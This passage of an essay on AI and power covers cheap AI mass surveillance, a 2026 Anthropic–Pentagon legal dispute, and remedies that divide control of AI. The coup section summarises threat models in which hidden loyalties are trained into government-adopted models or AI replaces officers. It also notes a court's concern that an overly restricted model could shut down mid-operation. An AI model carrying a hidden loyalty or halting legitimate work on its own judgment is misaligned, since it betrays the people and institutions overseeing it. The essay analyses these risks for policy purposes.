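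These are strong reasons not to rely on defence alone, but weaker reasons to prefer surveillance, which can also fail. Barnett and Scher accept that defence might prevent some disasters, and they suggest adding strict controls on the supply of dangerous technologies. For biology, that could mean screening DNA orders now and fitting air-cleaning equipment over the following years.

### AI as a cheap watcher

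Listening takes so much labour that even the Stasi's huge network of informers missed most of what East Germans said. AI removes much of that labour. People speak about 16,000 words a day, according to a 2007 study by Matthias Mehl and colleagues, and a person would need about an hour to read that many. Without AI, reading everything that 340 million Americans said each day would therefore take some 45 million full-time staff.

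An AI model could read transcripts of what people say at little cost. Sixteen thousand words a day comes to about 8 million tokens (the word fragments that models process) a year. At 10 cents per million tokens, a typical price for a small model, reading them would cost about 80 cents per person per year, or some $270 million for the whole country. Recording and transcribing the speech would cost more, but emails and text messages need no transcription.

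Governments can also obtain much of the material without installing anything. Amodei explained in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that US law lets agencies buy records of people's movements, browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may reveal little, but AI can combine them into a detailed picture of someone's life. Professor David Bader says in The Hill's *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (2026) that profiling millions of Americans this way used to be impractical and that the law has not caught up.

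Cheap surveillance that is far too inaccurate to prevent terrorism could still work well for a tyrant looking for dissidents, because dissidents are far more common than plotters. Suppose a system detects 99 per cent of the people it is looking for and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everybody else. If one person in a million is a plotter, only about one in 10,000 of the people flagged will be a plotter. If one person in ten opposes the government, 92 per cent of the people flagged as opponents will be correctly identified.

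Amodei fears that a powerful AI could list everyone who disagrees with a government, including people who have never openly said so, and find "pockets of disloyalty" before they grow. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) had already warned in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* that AI surveillance was greatly increasing what states know about their citizens and their power over them. Beraja and colleagues' study of Chinese police purchases suggests that even facial recognition, a much simpler tool, helps to suppress local unrest.

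### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In February 2026, surveillance became a point of dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, one of its suppliers. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, while Anthropic wanted assurances that nobody would use it for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In a statement on 26 February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that he supported lawful foreign intelligence work but could not accept the Pentagon's terms. He said officials had threatened to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and to use emergency powers to force it to remove the restrictions.

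According to the digital rights group EFF (2026), the Pentagon's position was that contractors should not dictate how the military uses their products. That is a reasonable principle for an elected government, and the Pentagon's demand does not show that it was planning mass surveillance. But "lawful" is a weak limit if, as Amodei argues, mass surveillance with purchased data is legal only because legislators never imagined what AI could do with it.

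In March the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* explains that it did so in two letters, each relying on a different law. Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts, which reached opposite conclusions:

- **San Francisco, 27 August.** Judge Rita Lin struck down one designation as unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), she noted that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic afterwards, which made little sense if it really feared sabotage.
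- **Washington, 25 September.** A federal appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority rejected the claim of retaliation. It accepted that an overly restricted model might shut down unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail.

Both rulings can stand because they concern separate decisions. The government had already told the appeals court this, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026).

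On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argued that the September ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. On 20 November, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the government since 2018. The September ruling still stood then.

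Whichever side wins, a supplier's refusal is poor protection against surveillance because the government can go to another supplier. By September, the Pentagon was already moving its classified work to other models, as Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. It could also download a model and use it without anyone's consent.

EFF welcomed Judge Lin's decision but said people's privacy should not depend on private negotiations between officials and an AI company. It wants Congress to pass privacy laws. Amodei also favours legislation, including a ban on using purchased data for bulk surveillance. A law could bind every agency and supplier, but only if courts could find out what the agencies were doing.

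### Controls that concentrate power

Measures that keep dangerous AI away from terrorists can also leave only a few people in control of it. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three ways a small group might use AI to seize control of a country. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only them. Someone could train a hidden loyalty into a model that the government later adopts. Or one group could gain exclusive access to the most capable systems and use them to plan a takeover or attack its opponents' computers.

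In his January essay, Amodei similarly worries about having too few "fingers on the button". Suppose a coup needs 100 officers to cooperate, and each independently has a 5 per cent chance of refusing. The chance that all of them obey is about 0.6 per cent. If AI reduced the number of people needed to three, that chance would rise to 86 per cent. Real officers influence one another, as they did in Leipzig in 1989, but the need for many accomplices is still one of the main obstacles to a coup.

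Barnett and Scher's ratings of four possible futures show how hard it is to reduce both the risk of misuse and the risk of locking in a harmful regime. Freitas faced much the same choice between terrorists and tyrants. They rate the risk of misuse as high and the risk of lock-in as medium if governments leave AI companies mostly alone. A single national project run by the United States gets a low rating for misuse but a high one for lock-in. Barnett and Scher's preferred plan, an international halt, also gets a medium rating for lock-in, and none of the four gets a low one.

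Even monitoring chips carries some of this risk. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that central control over computing could help established companies shut out competitors, suppress academic research and give authoritarian governments a new tool. A corrupt official with a register of chips might be able to cut off a university's or an opposition newspaper's access to computing, but could not use the register to read anyone's messages.

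*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that better surveillance could help identify people plotting a coup, as well as bioterrorists. This might work against army officers, but it would fail if the plotters ran the surveillance system. The people best placed to carry out a coup with AI would probably include those running that system.

Most of the remedies therefore divide control of AI. Davidson and colleagues recommend checking models for hidden loyalties and giving several institutions access to the strongest systems. Amodei would give courts and legislatures, as well as commanders, oversight of autonomous weapons. He also proposes giving anyone facing legal or regulatory action access to AI at least as capable as the government's. He includes companies like his own among the dangers, and writes that neither they nor governments can safely be "fully entrusted" with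 AI.

In a follow-up essay in January 2025, Buterin suggested a way to build this principle into the chips. Large AI computers would stop unless they received approval every week from three international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The approval would apply to every machine at once, so the three bodies could pause all large-scale AI in an emergency but could not switch off one rival alone. The design would need no information about what anyone was using the chips for, but it would do nothing about small computers running downloaded models, and governments would have to trust the chip makers not to leave a way around it.
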